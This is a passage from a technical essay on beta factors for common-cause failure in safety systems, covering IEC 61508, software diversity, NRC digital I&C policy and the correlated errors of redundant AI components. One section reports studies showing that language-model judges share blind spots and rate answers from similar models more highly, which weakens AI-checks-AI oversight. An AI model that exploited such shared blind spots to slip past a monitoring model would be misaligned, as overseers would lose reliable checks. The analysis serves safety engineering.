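| One | 2.2% to 4.0% | 4.3% to 7.7% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| None | 0.02% to 2.0% | 0.05% to 3.9% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With one double failure, the pair is in the SIL 3 band whichever prior the analyst picks. With none, it could be in SIL 3 or SIL 4, depending on the prior. Using only a middle prior, with an expectation of 5% and a weight of 10, would have given a β of 2.0% and a PFD of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and readers would not have seen that another reasonable analyst might have claimed SIL 4. The operators would need about 107 failure events without a double failure to bring the whole range inside SIL 4.

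The analyst still has to use judgment to choose the bounds, but the range shows how much that judgment affects the result. The range doesn't include disagreement over the counts themselves, such as the 4 to 9 double failures in the diesel records, though an analyst can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest counts. Troffaes and colleagues also use bounds instead of a single value for the overall failure rate.

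### Which uses survive

A simpler approach is to work backwards and ask how large β would have to be to change the decision. The sensor pair drops out of SIL 4 at a β of 1.7% but stays within SIL 3 up to about 22%. An engineer who needs only SIL 3 from the sensors therefore doesn't have to settle the checklist's exact result. But if the sensors may use only a third of the SIL 3 allowance, the limit on β drops to 7%, so the pair passes with the checklist's 5% and fails with the 15% that SINTEF suggests for pressure transmitters. In that case, the engineer needs field evidence, more frequent tests or a better design.

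The boundary is partly a social choice. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that the standard defines tolerable risk by the "current values of society" without explaining who accepts the risk or how to determine those values. A PFD slightly to either side of such a boundary is therefore little cause for alarm or reassurance.

None of the five objections rules out using a β to avoid assuming independence or to limit the reliability claimed for redundancy, because both uses require only that the true value is well above zero. Whether other uses are justified depends on which premise they rely on.

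| Objection | What it rules out | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures may not follow the failure rate | Claiming that a better component reduces them in proportion | Applying β to components that fail about as often as those it came from |
| A measure may prevent single and joint failures alike | Lowering both λ and β for the same measure without evidence | Some credit for measures that act only on the coupling |
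| The weights are untested and defences overlap | Choosing between two designs by their scores | Using the questions to search for shared causes |
| Plants differ | Treating another plant's β as one's own | Starting from an industry range and updating it with local records |
| Assessors and coders disagree | Relying on a score close to the edge of a row | Conclusions that hold for every plausible score or count |

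A SIL 4 claim for a redundant pair is the hardest to defend. For these sensors, even a perfect score on the 1997 checklist would not bring β below the 1.7% the claim requires.

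## Why the checklist gives software no beta factor

The checklist in Annex D of IEC 61508-6 estimates β only for hardware. A fault in a program can disable every channel that runs it, but the checklist score doesn't depend on whether the program has a fault. In the 1997 draft, IEC emphasizes that users should not treat the result as an overall failure rate that includes software.

The omission matters most for redundant systems. Suppose both pressure sensors from the earlier calculations contain the same program, which fails on one demand in 10,000. The PFD of a single sensor rises from 4.4 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³, about 2%. For the pair, at a hardware β of 5%, it rises from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 40%. IEC notes that leftover systematic failures hardly affect the calculation for a single channel but cause "substantial errors" for several.

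### IEC's reasons

IEC's main reason is that β is a share of random hardware failures, and the rate of those failures does not depend on the software. Suppose two controllers have identical circuit boards, which fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour. One runs a short program that compares a pressure with a limit. The other runs a long program that also filters the signal, corrects it for temperature and exchanges data with three other systems. At a β of 5%, the calculation gives a redundant pair of either controller a common-cause failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, although the long program has far more places for a mistake. More data would not help, because the calculation has no input that describes the program.

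IEC adds that reports of common-cause failures generally cover only hardware, the main concern of hardware manufacturers. Data on digital systems remain scarce. In *Représentation des défaillances de cause commune d'un système programmé de grande taille*, Deleuze, Brinzei and Villaume (2014) name hardware, software and human error as three sources of common-cause failure in nuclear control systems, and find too few events to learn much from. In *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, Liu and Ma (2026) still list common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges of digital systems in American plants.

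IEC also considered it impracticable to model systematic failures such as those of software. A program fails whenever its inputs reach a fault, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on how often the plant produces those inputs. The same program can therefore run without failing in one plant but be dangerous in another.

Finally, IEC relies on the software development techniques that Part 3 of the standard prescribes to make software-related common-cause failures acceptably rare for the target SIL. A project that follows Part 3 in effect adds zero for software, and nothing in the PFD calculation tests the assumption that the techniques work well enough.

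### Copies of one program

Identical copies of a program share every design fault. If they also receive the same inputs and hold the same stored data, one copy fails exactly when the other does, so β for these faults is 1.

In a real plant the beta factor can be slightly lower. Two sensors on one vessel never read exactly the same pressure, so a fault that appears only at one precise value may affect one copy and not the other. Shorthill and colleagues give the example of a maintenance procedure that shuts down half of a system, so that a triggering event can reach only the half still running. Such differences help against narrow faults, but not if the programmer entered the wrong trip limit, because both copies will then fail to trip over the same wide range of dangerous pressures.

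### Separate programs, same difficult inputs

A company can have a different team write the program for each channel instead of using copies of one program. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why such programs should not be expected to fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

Competent teams could write many different programs from one specification. For any input x, let θ(x) be the probability that one of these programs, picked at random, fails on x. θ is high for inputs that are hard to handle and low for easy ones. The probability that a randomly picked program fails on a random input in service is E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in service.

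Now pick two programs independently. On a particular input x, both fail with a probability of θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product rule. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. A variance can't be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Dividing by E[θ] gives the conditional failure probability, which is the probability that one program fails on an input given that the other fails on it:

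E[θ²]/E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

The teams work independently, but both programs receive the same input. Similarly, if one student gets an exam question wrong, the question is probably hard, so another student is more likely to get it wrong too, even if neither copied. The derivation doesn't depend on how the programs are produced, so it also applies to AI components.

In each row of the table, a single program fails on 0.5% of inputs, and θ is zero outside the difficult ones.

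| Difficult inputs | θ on those inputs | One program fails | Both programs fail | Conditional failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.025% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |

When θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs, two programs fail together a hundred times as often as the product rule predicts, and the second program only halves the failure probability. A third program would halve it again, to 0.125%, whereas in Fleming's model a third channel barely reduces the failure probability once common causes dominate. The last row fits an error in the specification that every team implements faithfully, so adding programs doesn't help.

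The conditional failure probability therefore depends on how difficulty is spread across the inputs, and a project that writes only one or two programs cannot observe that spread. The formula also gives an average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair might fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones.

Knight and Leveson published an experiment in 1986 that tested whether versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-interception program from one specification, and each version ran on the same million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of these inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and as many as eight failed on a single input. This rules out independence for these programs, but we can't estimate β for industrial software from a small program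 written by students.

### Different methods

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. What is difficult with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ. Two programs then fail together with a probability of

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are difficult with one method tend to be easy with the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

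Suppose that each method has a θ of 0.5 on 1% of inputs and zero elsewhere. If the methods share no difficult inputs, the programs never fail together. If they share half of them, both programs fail on 0.125% of inputs, and the probability that one fails given that the other has failed is 25%. The joint failure probability matches the product rule when they share 1% of their difficult inputs, which is the overlap expected by chance. The teams would have to keep the overlap below 1% to make joint failures rarer than the product rule predicts.

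This is possible, especially if the channels use different measurements. For example, one channel could trip on high pressure and the other on high temperature. But some inputs are hard to handle with any method, such as a sequence of events that nobody considered when writing the specification.

Proving that the overlap is small would also be difficult. To show with 95% confidence that the conditional failure probability is below 5%, testers would need to observe about 59 failures of one program, with the other working correctly each time. If the first program fails on one demand in 10,000, that takes about 590,000 realistic test demands. A responsible developer would also correct each fault as soon as it appeared, so the final program would not be the one that produced the earlier failures.

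### Idaho's software beta factors

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and two universities have nevertheless given software a β. They want to include software in the risk assessment of nuclear control systems. Bao, Zhang and colleagues note in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) that there is no consensus method for modelling software reliability in these systems.

Shorthill and colleagues adapted Humphreys' hardware scheme, in which A is the worst grade and E the best. They changed the weights, divided the total by 100,000 and raised the upper limit of β from 30% to 99.9%. They also replaced physical separation with input similarity, because moving two computers apart does not affect their software unless it changes their operating conditions.

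| Attribute | Number for A | Number for E | Share of the worst total | Share in the hardware scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 23,976 | 24 | 24% | 12% |
| Input similarity (hardware: separation) | 23,976 | 24 | 24% | 16% |
| Operator interaction | 11,988 | 12 | 12% | 20% |
| Tests | 11,988 | 12 | 12% | 8% |
| Understanding | 7,992 | 8 | 8% | 12% |
| Analysis | 7,992 | 8 | 8% | 12% |
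| Safety culture | 6,993 | 7 | 7% | 10% |
| Control | 4,995 | 5 | 5% | 12% |

The researchers adopted this scheme because they lacked data on software failures, so they based the weights on judgment. They gave the most weight to attributes that make the channels differ, and set the upper limit close to 100% because they expected redundant copies to share most of their software failures.

Their case study is a reactor trip system with four divisions, each with its own sensors. Eight processors, two per division, compare the sensor signals with limits, and a second set of processors votes on the results. All processors within a set run the same software. For a fault that disables all eight comparison processors, the grades range from A for diversity and understanding to E for safety culture, and they add up to a β of 43%. The two processors in a division share their inputs as well as their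 software, so for a fault that disables just one pair, β is 57%.

One of these grades appears to be wrong. Shorthill and colleagues grade input similarity partly by the ratio of input sources to processors, here 4/8 or 0.5, and give the eight processors an A+, the grade just below A. Under their own scoring guide, identical programs with a ratio of exactly 0.5 should get a B, which would lower β from 43% to 37%.

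The table gives the resulting software failure probabilities.

| Processors | One fails alone | Both in a division fail | All fail | Total for one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Voting | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | not modelled | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ |

Software is 37 times as likely as hardware to disable all eight comparison processors through a common cause. Shorthill and colleagues remark that common-cause failures outweigh independent ones, as they had assumed. This agreement doesn't test the method, because they chose the weights and limits with that assumption in mind.

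The model treats 43% of the voting processors' software failures as affecting only one processor. This is hard to believe, because these processors run the same program on the same inputs, so nearly every software fault should disable all of them. For the comparison processors, whose inputs differ between divisions, the share is only 0.3%. The model therefore treats the more similar processors as more independent, because the comparison processors belong to two groups whose β values add up to 99.7%, while the voting processors belong to only one. Good grades for safety culture and testing also lower β, although better testing removes faults from every copy at once and doesn't make identical copies any less alike.

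For identical copies, a precise β would make little difference. Setting it to 100% would raise the probability of losing all the voting processors by a factor of 1.8 and of losing all the comparison processors by a factor of 2.3. The total failure probability of 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ matters far more. The researchers estimated it for the comparison processors with a separate method that combines Bayesian statistics with an analysis of human error, and assumed the same value for the voting processors.

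A software β would be more useful for choosing between identical and diverse programs. In this scheme, completely diverse voting programs with the same inputs would have a β of 33% instead of 57%. This credit is cautious and compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's model. But the scheme doesn't account for which inputs are difficult, so it can't distinguish a pair with a conditional failure probability of 5% from a pair with one of 50%.

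### What the American regulator accepts instead

The NRC does not require a β for software. Since 1993 it has classified common-cause failures of digital systems as events beyond those a plant must ordinarily be designed to withstand. In its view, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, but analysts can still work out their consequences. According to Nuclear News (2021), a National Research Council committee agreed with the NRC that common-cause software failures are credible and that digital systems need diversity, but also recommended including software failures in risk assessments.

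In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the NRC's staff asked the Commission to accept arguments based on risk, even for designs with no diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed in May 2023, with some edits. The result, NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (instrumentation and control), has four points:

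- The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the risk from the digital system warrants.
- The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure using realistic assumptions, a risk assessment or both.
- The applicant must show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure does not contribute significantly to risk. If the failure is significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, the plant needs a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one that compensates.
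- The control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that the same failure is unlikely to disable, unless another approach is equally safe.

Under NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), reviewers applying the policy can eliminate a potential common-cause failure from further consideration if the digital system contains enough diversity. To qualify, each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function by itself. The portions must not share a power supply, memory or communication module whose failure could disable the function, or an engineering tool whose failure could affect them all. Two processors with different programs can therefore fail the review because technicians configure both with the same tool. The 1997 checklist does not mention this shared cause.

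In this review, diversity gets either full credit or none, whereas Annex D awards points. This avoids false precision, but reviewers still have to judge how much diversity is enough. The NRC reasons that diverse portions will have different hidden defects, so a failure in one will not cause a failure in the others. Eckhardt and Lee's result is a reason for caution, because separately written programs can have different defects and still fail on the same difficult input. The NRC's argument is stronger if the portions also use different measurements or perform the function in different ways. An earlier report for the NRC, NUREG/CR-7007, proposed a numerical measure of diversity, but the NRC warns that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for accepting a design.

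Applicants can also rely on a diverse system outside the digital one. It may be an existing control system or an operator's manual action, and it need not meet the standards for safety equipment if its quality is good enough for the task.

Testing can replace diversity only for very simple devices. For that, the NRC requires tests of every combination and sequence of inputs, every executable path through the logic and every transition between operating states. A device with 16 on/off inputs has 65,536 combinations, which is manageable. With 64 inputs, testing the combinations alone would take about 585,000 years at a million tests per second.

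The review also covers failures that the PFD calculation leaves out, in which a system acts when it should not. For example, a software fault might start one division of the emergency cooling system and falsely report that the whole system had started. The NRC points out that operators could take longer to recognise and correct this than a complete failure to start.

Only the risk-informed route uses a probability. Under this route, applicants can assume that the common-cause failure is certain to happen and calculate how much this raises the frequencies of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity. If the first rises by less than one in a million per year and the second by less than one in ten million per year, the NRC treats the failure as not significant to risk, and standard design and verification processes are enough. Applicants can also use a probability below 1, but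 they must justify it and show that the plant still has adequate defence in depth.

That justification matters because the chosen value can greatly change the result. Suppose a plant needs its trip system once a year, the core is damaged if both the trip system and its backup fail, and the limit for core damage is once in a million years. If the software is certain to fail, the backup can be allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a million. With the Idaho value of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ for losing all eight comparison processors, it can be allowed to fail on one demand in 80.

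Bao and colleagues object that assuming failure is certain underestimates the safety benefit of digital systems and can lead owners to pay for diversity that hardly reduces risk. Their criticism of the cost is fair. They also report that their calculated software failure probabilities are "quite low", but those values depend on the same kind of judgment as the β, so they can't by themselves justify relaxing the requirement by a factor of 12,500.

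## What a beta factor for AI components would measure

Two neural networks can detect obstacles on the same road, or two language models can check the same message for dangerous instructions. These are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and not from rules that a programmer wrote. The Annex D checklist gives no β for them because they are software, and Eckhardt and Lee's result is a reason not to assume that they fail independently. But they make enough mistakes for researchers to count the shared ones. The closest counterpart to β is the conditional failure probability, the probability that one component fails on a case given that its partner fails on it.

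### The task, the failure and the cases

A conditional failure probability is specific to one pair of components, one definition of failure and one mix of cases. When either of two detectors can make a car brake, the dangerous failure is to miss an obstacle or report it too late for the car to stop. A false alarm is a separate failure with its own conditional probability. For two language models that check messages, the dangerous failure is to let through a message that they should block.

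A conditional failure probability needs a limit that separates success from failure, and that limit is often unclear. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams, avoids a pass/fail limit on detection distance because a late detection can still allow the car to slow before a collision. Two analysts who set the limit differently will get different probabilities from the same recordings.

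The mix of test cases should match what the components encounter in service. A test set of deliberately difficult images gives a different beta factor from a month of ordinary driving, even for the same detectors.

If two components fail at different rates, the probability that B fails when A fails differs from the probability that A fails when B fails. Suppose that A fails on 2% of cases, B on 10%, and both on 1%. Then B fails on 50% of the cases where A fails, and A fails on 10% of the cases where B fails. Multiplying either value by the failure rate of the component it is conditioned on gives the correct joint probability (2% × 50% or 10% × 10%). For diverse sensors, analysts need a convention for which failure rate to multiply by β. With a test set, they don't need one because they can count the joint failures directly.

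### Three counts of shared errors

Published figures on shared errors measure at least three different things. Suppose two components each err on 100 of 1,000 cases, and both err on 50.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 850 | 50 |
| A wrong | 50 | 50 |

Two AI components are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and both are wrong on 50 cases. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 50% of the time. If their errors were independent, this figure would be 10%, and both would be wrong on only 10 cases.

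Agreement beyond chance removes the overlap that independent errors would produce anyway. The conditional failure probability is 40 percentage points above the independent value, out of a possible 90, so the excess is

(0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 44%.

Fleming's model gives a value between the two. It attributes 47 of the 50 joint errors to a shared cause and three to coincidence when fitted to these counts, so β would be 47%. The pressure sensors in the earlier calculations rarely fail, so all three values are close to 5% and the choice between them hardly matters.

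*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes an older measure, error consistency, which is based on how often two components are both right or both wrong. In the example this happens in 900 cases, and it would happen in 820 if the components were independent. The excess is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) of the largest possible excess, again 44%. The two calculations match whenever both components err equally often.

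Without this correction, agreement is a poor guide to dependence. If independent components would agree on 82% of cases, an agreement of 90% indicates less dependence than it seems to. Agreement is almost useless for rare failures, because two components that each fail on one case in 1,000 agree on at least 99.8% of cases even if they never fail together.

Neither count so far depends on what the wrong answers were. When the components have to name an object, one may call a cyclist a pedestrian while the other calls the cyclist a signpost. If they give the same wrong name on 30 of their 50 joint errors, they are wrong in the same way on 3% of all cases, or 60% of the cases on which both are wrong. The 60% doesn't measure how often both are wrong, because a pair that errs together only once in a million cases could still give the same wrong answer on every joint error.

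Goel and colleagues criticise error consistency for counting two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers. Their measure, CAPA, compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible answer and corrects for chance. CAPA measures the similarity of two models better than error consistency does, but it can't be converted into the failure probability of a redundant pair.

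### Shutdown and majority vote

In a 1oo2 shutdown, the designers know the safe action in advance. The car fails to brake only if both detectors miss the obstacle, so the conditional failure probability is the quantity that matters. In the example, the pair fails on 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, so adding the second detector halves the failure probability. If the detectors failed independently, adding it would divide the probability by ten. Designers might hope to remove the part of the overlap that exceeds chance, but a joint miss is equally dangerous whether it comes from coincidence or a shared weakness.

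In a majority vote, nobody knows in advance which answer is right, so two wrong components can outvote a correct one. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions, each model is wrong on 10% of them, and each pair is wrong together on 5%. Adding the figures for the three pairs gives 15%, but this counts each question that all three models get wrong three times. The vote therefore fails on 15% of questions minus twice the share that all three get wrong. That share can be anywhere from zero to 5%, so the vote fails on between 5% and 15% of questions, and above 10% it is worse than a single model. Every pair has the same conditional failure probability of 50% throughout this range.

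With more than two possible answers, the vote also depends on whether the wrong answers coincide. A wrong answer can win only if at least two of the three models choose it. If two models are wrong in different ways and the third is right, no answer has a majority, and the system can treat the disagreement as an alarm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

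Comparing components also can't detect errors on which they all agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that all four language models on a panel gave the same wrong answer to about 2 to 3% of 198 science questions. On one chemistry question, all four gave the energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

For more than two components, measuring every pair is not enough. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%. There was no such gap for pairs, and it widened as Chen added models. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The underlying point doesn't depend on that count, because groups of three or more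 can have identical pairwise correlations and different rates of total failure. (Chen writes the rate of total failure as β, but it is a share of all cases and not a beta factor.)

### How much errors overlap

The largest studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%, so the excess over chance is 34% and 40% of the maximum possible excess.

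Random choice is a lenient baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one, estimating for each question how often the wrong answers of other models coincide. The stricter baseline is better for testing whether two models share something beyond the difficulty of the questions. For a vote, the uncorrected 60% is more relevant, because a plausible wrong option can win even when the models have little in common.

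Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers and similar sizes. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They also tested models as judges of each other's answers, with nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 questions. A judge from the Qwen2.5 family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's free-text answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. When one model writes and another checks, the two therefore also behave like a redundant pair with a shared weakness, because the checker tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

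These two studies don't report how often one model fails given that another has. Two papers from October 2026 contain enough detail to calculate it.

*FinGREAT* (2026) compares the errors of 44 language models that sorted 483 passages from financial documents into categories. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate. At least one was wrong on 43 passages and both were wrong on 27, so each made 35 errors. The conditional probability that one model was wrong, given that the other was, is therefore 27/35, or 77%, compared with 7% if their errors were independent.

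The perception example comes from Nagao and Machida (2026), *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They evaluated all 21 pairs of seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each pair, they report the average share of objects on which both detectors were wrong and the share on which at least one was. These two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' individual error rates, so half their total is the average error rate. For YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, the shares are 9.6% and 27.5%, which gives an average error rate of 18.5% and a conditional failure probability of 9.6/18.5, or 52%. The table includes the detector pairs with the lowest, middle and highest values.

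| Pair | One errs (average) | Both err | Conditional failure probability | Excess over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 7.2% | 5.6% | 77% | 75% |
| FCOS and SSD | 19.6% | 7.1% | 36% | 20% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 18.5% | 9.6% | 52% | 41% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 18.8% | 14.5% | 77% | 72% |

In a 1oo2 arrangement, a second component with these values would reduce the failure probability by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.8.

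Both measurements have weaknesses. With 35 errors per model, the 77% for the language models could plausibly be anything from 60% to 90%. Wrong or ambiguous reference answers would inflate it, because two models that were both right would appear to share an error, and *FinGREAT* does not rule this out. If ten of the 27 shared errors came from such answers, the true value would be 17/25, or 68%. Nagao and Machida count false detections together with misses, although only misses matter for an emergency brake. Their images come from a simulated drive, so many probably show the same objects a moment apart. Their detectors also err far too often for any safety function.

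Measurements of whole panels also show strong dependence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. About half of the errors on these items were wrong answers of "contradiction", so the judges shared a bias toward that answer as well as a set of difficult items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the usual formula, the panel is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

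The exact percentages will change with new models and test sets. But dependence this strong, on tasks as different as reading financial documents and finding cars, means that independence can't be the default assumption.

### Why a benchmark figure is not a β

A conditional failure probability of 50% is much higher than the 11% to 20% that Hauge and colleagues suggest for sensors and valves, but the two figures aren't interchangeable in a calculation. β is a share of λ, the rate at which hardware breaks down. A learned component, like any other program, fails because of its input. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun has no broken hardware to repair.

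The formula for a redundant pair therefore doesn't apply. Its common-cause term, βλτ/2, grows with the test interval τ, but testing a detector twice as often doesn't make it miss fewer pedestrians. The equivalent calculation multiplies the failure probability of one component by the conditional failure probability of the other. If a detector misses one obstacle in 1,000 and its partner also misses half of those, the pair misses one in 2,000. The computers that run the detectors wear out, so they have a λ and a β of their own, and a full assessment has to include both kinds of failure. Werling and colleagues likewise use fault trees for random hardware failures and a separate statistical model for the sensors' performance limits.

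The conditional failure probability also depends on the cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of obstacles by day and 40% at night, and their misses are independent within each condition.

| Share of obstacles met at night | One detector misses | Both miss | Conditional failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 0.36% | 13% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 34% |
| 100% | 40% | 16% | 40% |

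This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, with darkness making some cases harder than others. The detectors are the same in every row, and a benchmark gives only the row that matches its own mix of cases.

Werling and colleagues treat the driving scenario as a common cause. For example, they note that radar and lidar (a laser scanner) may both fail to separate a stationary object from the background. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario. In a simplified example at the start of their paper, a camera, a lidar and a radar vote 2oo3 on whether a pedestrian is ahead. The calculated failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ if the sensors fail independently. If the worse sensor in every pair also missed a tenth of what the better one missed, the probability would be roughly 18 to 36 times higher.

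Even the form of the question can change the result. Chen gave a group of language models 79 science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. Each question was answered correctly by at least one model when the options were given, but all the models got ten questions wrong without them. A lucky guess among four options can hide a shared gap in knowledge, and a component that has to produce its own answer in service won't have options to choose from.

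The hardest problem is that rare failures matter for safety functions, but benchmarks mostly record common ones. Suppose two components each err on 10% of cases for unrelated reasons and share a blind spot that defeats both on another 0.1%. The conditional failure probability is 11%, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and a test would probably not reveal the blind spot. The developers then improve both components until their unrelated errors fall to 0.1%. The unchanged blind spot now accounts for half of each component's errors, so the conditional failure probability is 50%. An engineer who still used 11% would underestimate joint failures by a factor of more than four. A hardware engineer would make the same mistake by keeping the same β after buying better sensors for a vessel with a plugged tap.

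Dependence could also fall as components improve. If the developers find the shared blind spot and train both components on examples of it, the remaining errors may be largely unrelated. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues observed a trend that suggests the opposite, but it concerns how similar the wrong answers are, not how often both models are wrong. The models they studied also still err on a sizeable share of the questions. The pairs for which we can calculate a conditional failure probability err on 7% to 20% of cases, and those results don't show how much their errors would overlap if each model erred on one case in 10,000.

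## Whether redundant AI components could earn a safety credit

The Annex D checklist gives a credit for a second pressure sensor. At a β of 5%, a designer can claim that the pair in the earlier calculations fails 18 times less often than one sensor alone. The checklist gives no credit for a second neural network, even if it catches some of the first network's mistakes.

### The case for a credit

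Giving no credit assumes that the second component fails whenever its partner does. The few pairs with published counts do better than that, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. A rule that ignores this gives developers no reason to pay for a second component. The rule also fits poorly with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report recommends an architecture that tolerates failures over efforts to improve the AI alone.

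Learned components are also easier to study than valves. The Norwegian review drew on only about 800 dangerous undetected failures, whereas researchers can run two detectors on thousands of recorded images in an afternoon and count their joint mistakes before anyone installs the product.

A value of β for redundant AI components needs better evidence than the hardware values engineers already accept, which rest largely on judgment. In hardware, a guessed β replaces an assumption that components fail independently, so it lowers the claimed reliability. Redundant AI components start with no credit, so giving them credit based on a guessed β raises it.

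The most practical argument for a credit is that redundancy could reduce the testing needed. Werling and colleagues describe an "Approval Trap", in which a company builds an automated car first and then needs a large fleet and many years to show that it is safe. In their example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, the failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ comes from only 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by 99%. They make this assumption only for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance.

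### Three networks as a "safe fault"

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, tried to fit redundant learned components into existing standards, starting from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. That standard treats three or more independent hardware faults as a "safe fault" that needs no further measures. Morikawa and Matsubara believe wrong outputs from three or more redundant learned components could count in the same way, provided the components work independently.

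To earn a safety credit, redundant AI components would have to differ from each other in design and run on separate hardware. They could differ in their inputs and functions, or in their models, training data and development teams. Each component would also need its own means of detecting a fault and stopping its output.

The idea is reasonable for hardware, because three rare and unrelated faults almost never coincide. If three detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. But if the second detector misses half of the obstacles that the first misses, and the third misses half of those that the first two both miss, all three miss one in 4,000. The argument therefore depends entirely on independence, and Morikawa and Matsubara set no limit on how much the errors may overlap.

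They doubt whether learned components can reach error rates as low as those of hardware, and they do not claim that redundancy lowers the integrity level each component must meet. They scored five safety concepts for cost and difficulty. Redundancy scored worst, with 11 points, compared with 7 for a separate safety monitor and 5 for the best options.

The idea has since entered official guidance. TR 5469 lists redundant learned components with a voter as one of its architectures, and describes independently trained models as unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. The measurements on pairs of detectors and language models show that this is not generally true.

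### Mobileye's approximate independence

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, aim for a more ambitious target of no more than one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours. They propose three sensing subsystems, each built independently on a different technology, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

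They don't require full independence. They call two failures r₁ and r₂ "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c × P(r₁) × P(r₂).

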